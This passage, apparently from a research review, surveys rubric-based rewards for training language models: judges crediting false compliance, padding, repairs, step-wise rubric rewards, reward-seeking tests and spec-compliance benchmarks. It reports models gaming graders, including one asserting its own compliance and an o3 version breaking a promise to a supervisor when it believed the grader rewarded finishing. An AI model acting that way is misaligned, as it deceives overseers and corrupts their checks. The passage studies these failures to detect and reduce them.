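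Mahmoud and colleagues measured this effect by training copies of Qwen2.5 7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria the judge had just begun to credit and asked three leading models whether the answers met them. The table shows how much of the new credit all three rejected, weighted by each criterion's importance.

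| Judge in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The medical model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench between steps 200 and 450, while GPT-4o mini kept giving it higher rewards. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The share of false credit could rise because a model was running out of real improvements to make, but that alone would not explain the loss on HealthBench.

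The errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36%, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as an action without a deadline. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic, such as a promise about recurrence where the criterion required an action. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

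In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) found that training with the most accurate existing judge that compares answers in pairs produced a model that asserted its own compliance. After training, the model followed instructions less well than before on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check.

### When the rubric pays for padding

A better judge doesn't help with faults that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. When given the medical rubrics, the three models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained version on 78.4%. They rated the trained version's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

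The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could mislead. A rubric made of required items should reduce omissions, but it also rewards a model for mentioning everything that might be on the list. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since the researchers didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

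### Proposed repairs

Liu and Wang's judge can run short programs to count words or check a format. It also separates hard rules from qualities that an answer can have to some degree:

*score* = *h* + *q*/101

Here *h* is the number of hard rules the answer meets, and *q* is its average quality from 0 to 100. The quality term is below 1, so it only decides between answers that meet the same number of hard rules. If the hard rules for the restaurant review are that it must be one sentence long and use "delicious" five times, Zhou and colleagues' two-sentence review meets one rule and scores at most 1.99. The endless repetition meets both and scores at least 2. A sensible one-sentence review would beat either of them. Strict priorities therefore work only if the hard rules include every essential requirement, so here they would also have to require that the review make sense.

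In *Rubrics as Rewards*, an answer can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes grouping criteria that must all hold and scoring them as a single item. If the times, the action and the number of customers formed one item with a combined weight of 2.7, both judges would give the draft outage report 1.2 / 3.9, or 0.31. The drawback, which Zhang also encountered with all-or-nothing rewards, is that the model has less to learn from when every answer in a GRPO group fails the same item.

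In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge decides for each criterion whether an ordinary judge would accept the answer and whether the answer still meets the criterion when shortcuts are ignored. The judge's prompt lists shortcuts such as claiming to be complete, repeating the rubric's keywords, and announcing a calculation without doing it.

Rubrics can also change during training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, describes systems that compare the model's latest answers with reference answers and add criteria, including penalties for new ways of gaming the score. The survey also cites a test in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge to 42.9%, from 55.6% with no rubric.

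Developers can also stop training before the model's answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues show the model the rubric, collect its answers, and calculate how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked. Calculating it requires no second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead compares the training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps. It also tracks the reward on the training task, because a fix that only slowed learning would also reduce cheating.

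### Step-wise rubric rewards

Most rubric rewards give one score to a whole answer, including any reasoning in it. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the steps in 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and a single score would reward them. It would also penalise the 49.9% of steps that were right in solutions with the wrong answer.

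Their method attaches each rubric item to a step. Items for sound working share a budget of 0.8 points, items for unusually good ideas share 1.0, and items for known errors share a penalty of 1.0. The program adds up the points for each step and compares them with the same step in the model's other solutions:

*advantage of a word in step k* = *A*(*answer*) + (*d*ₖ − *m*ₖ) / *s*ₖ

*A*(*answer*) is the usual GRPO advantage, based almost entirely on whether the final answer is right. *d*ₖ is the number of points given to step *k*, and *m*ₖ and *s*ₖ are the average and standard deviation of those points across solutions. In a solution with a wrong answer, a good step can therefore offset some or all of the penalty.

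Compared with ordinary rubric rewards, the new method raised average accuracy across six mathematics tests by 3.57 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. On one competition, the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. Ordinary rubric rewards had also taught the model to recheck its work over and over, in 48.1% of solutions. The new method reduced this to 26.5%.

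Xie and colleagues write that no solution can raise its advantage by gaming the rubric, but their formula adds the rubric's points to the advantage, so a step that fools the judge still gets a higher advantage. The method also needs an answer key for the main reward, and most compliance questions outside a training set have none.

### Meeting the standard or pleasing the grader

A model that follows the standard and one that tries to please the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the standard requires. Their behaviour diverges once the grader's preferences differ from the developer's. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model's behaviour reward-seeking when it depends on what the model believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text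 in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and a version of OpenAI's o3 answered 4.

Telling a model in the prompt what its grader likes is an unreliable test, because the model may disbelieve it or recognise the test. The researchers instead fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the developer prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, give the measure:

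*grader gap* = rate(*grader prefers it, developer doesn't*) − rate(*developer prefers it, grader doesn't*)

The rate is how often the model shows the behaviour. The test is like the changed-rule test, except that the task stays fixed while the model's belief about its grader changes.

They applied it to versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needs to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learnt that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learnt that the grader rewards honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, though they don't show how the released o3 behaves. Training gpt-oss-120b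 to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its gap on a question of coding style from 33 to 86 points.

This kind of behaviour is hard to train away. If developers penalise a broken promise, the model may learn only that this grader penalises broken promises. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Apollo Research and OpenAI used deliberative alignment to discourage covert rule-breaking. The training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

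### Measuring compliance with published specifications

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave: the Model Spec and Claude's Constitution. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested whether models follow them. They extracted 1,003 obligations from these two documents and nine others, mostly laws and financial rules. A panel of three models kept the obligations that a chatbot could meet or break in a single response. For each one, the researchers wrote four prompts: a direct request, a scenario, a borderline case and one that pushes the model to break the rule.

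Claude Opus 4.5 judged each response as compliant (0), marginal (0.5) or a violation (1), leaving out responses that didn't engage with the prompt. The overall score is

*compliance* = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

where *v*ᵢ is the average for obligation *i*. The weight *w*ᵢ is 5 for a "must" and 1.5 for a "should". A model that breaks one "must" on one prompt in four and one "should" every time scores 1 − (1.25 + 1.5) / 6.5, or 0.58.

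GPT-4o broke the Model Spec's "must" rules on 36.2% of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the "must" rules in Claude's Constitution on 3.4% of prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke them. But the Model Spec seems harder to follow, since both Claude models broke its rules on about 19% of prompts. GPT-4o is also sixteen months older than the version of the Model Spec used. On a matched set of prompts, GPT-5.5, which came out after that version, broke 31.7% of the "must" rules, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o.

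These rates depend heavily on the judge. Rhodes and Singer gave the same stored responses to two more judges, and the table shows how often each found a violation of a "must" in the developer's own document.

| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 3.7% | 7.4% |

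The figures are imprecise because they come from only 40 responses by GPT-4o and 27 by each Claude model. They show no sign that judges favour their own company's models, since OpenAI's judge assessed GPT-4o more harshly than the other judges did. The two extra judges ranked the models identically by overall compliance, and their ranking differed from Claude Opus 4.5's only in swapping two models with nearly equal scores.

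All the rates may also be somewhat too high, because extraction sometimes dropped a rule's exceptions, so a model that correctly relied on one would be counted as breaking the rule. BMMS is therefore better for comparing models than for deciding whether one is compliant enough. For example, a company that tolerated violations on at most 30% of these prompts would accept GPT-4o with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge but reject it with either of the other two judges.
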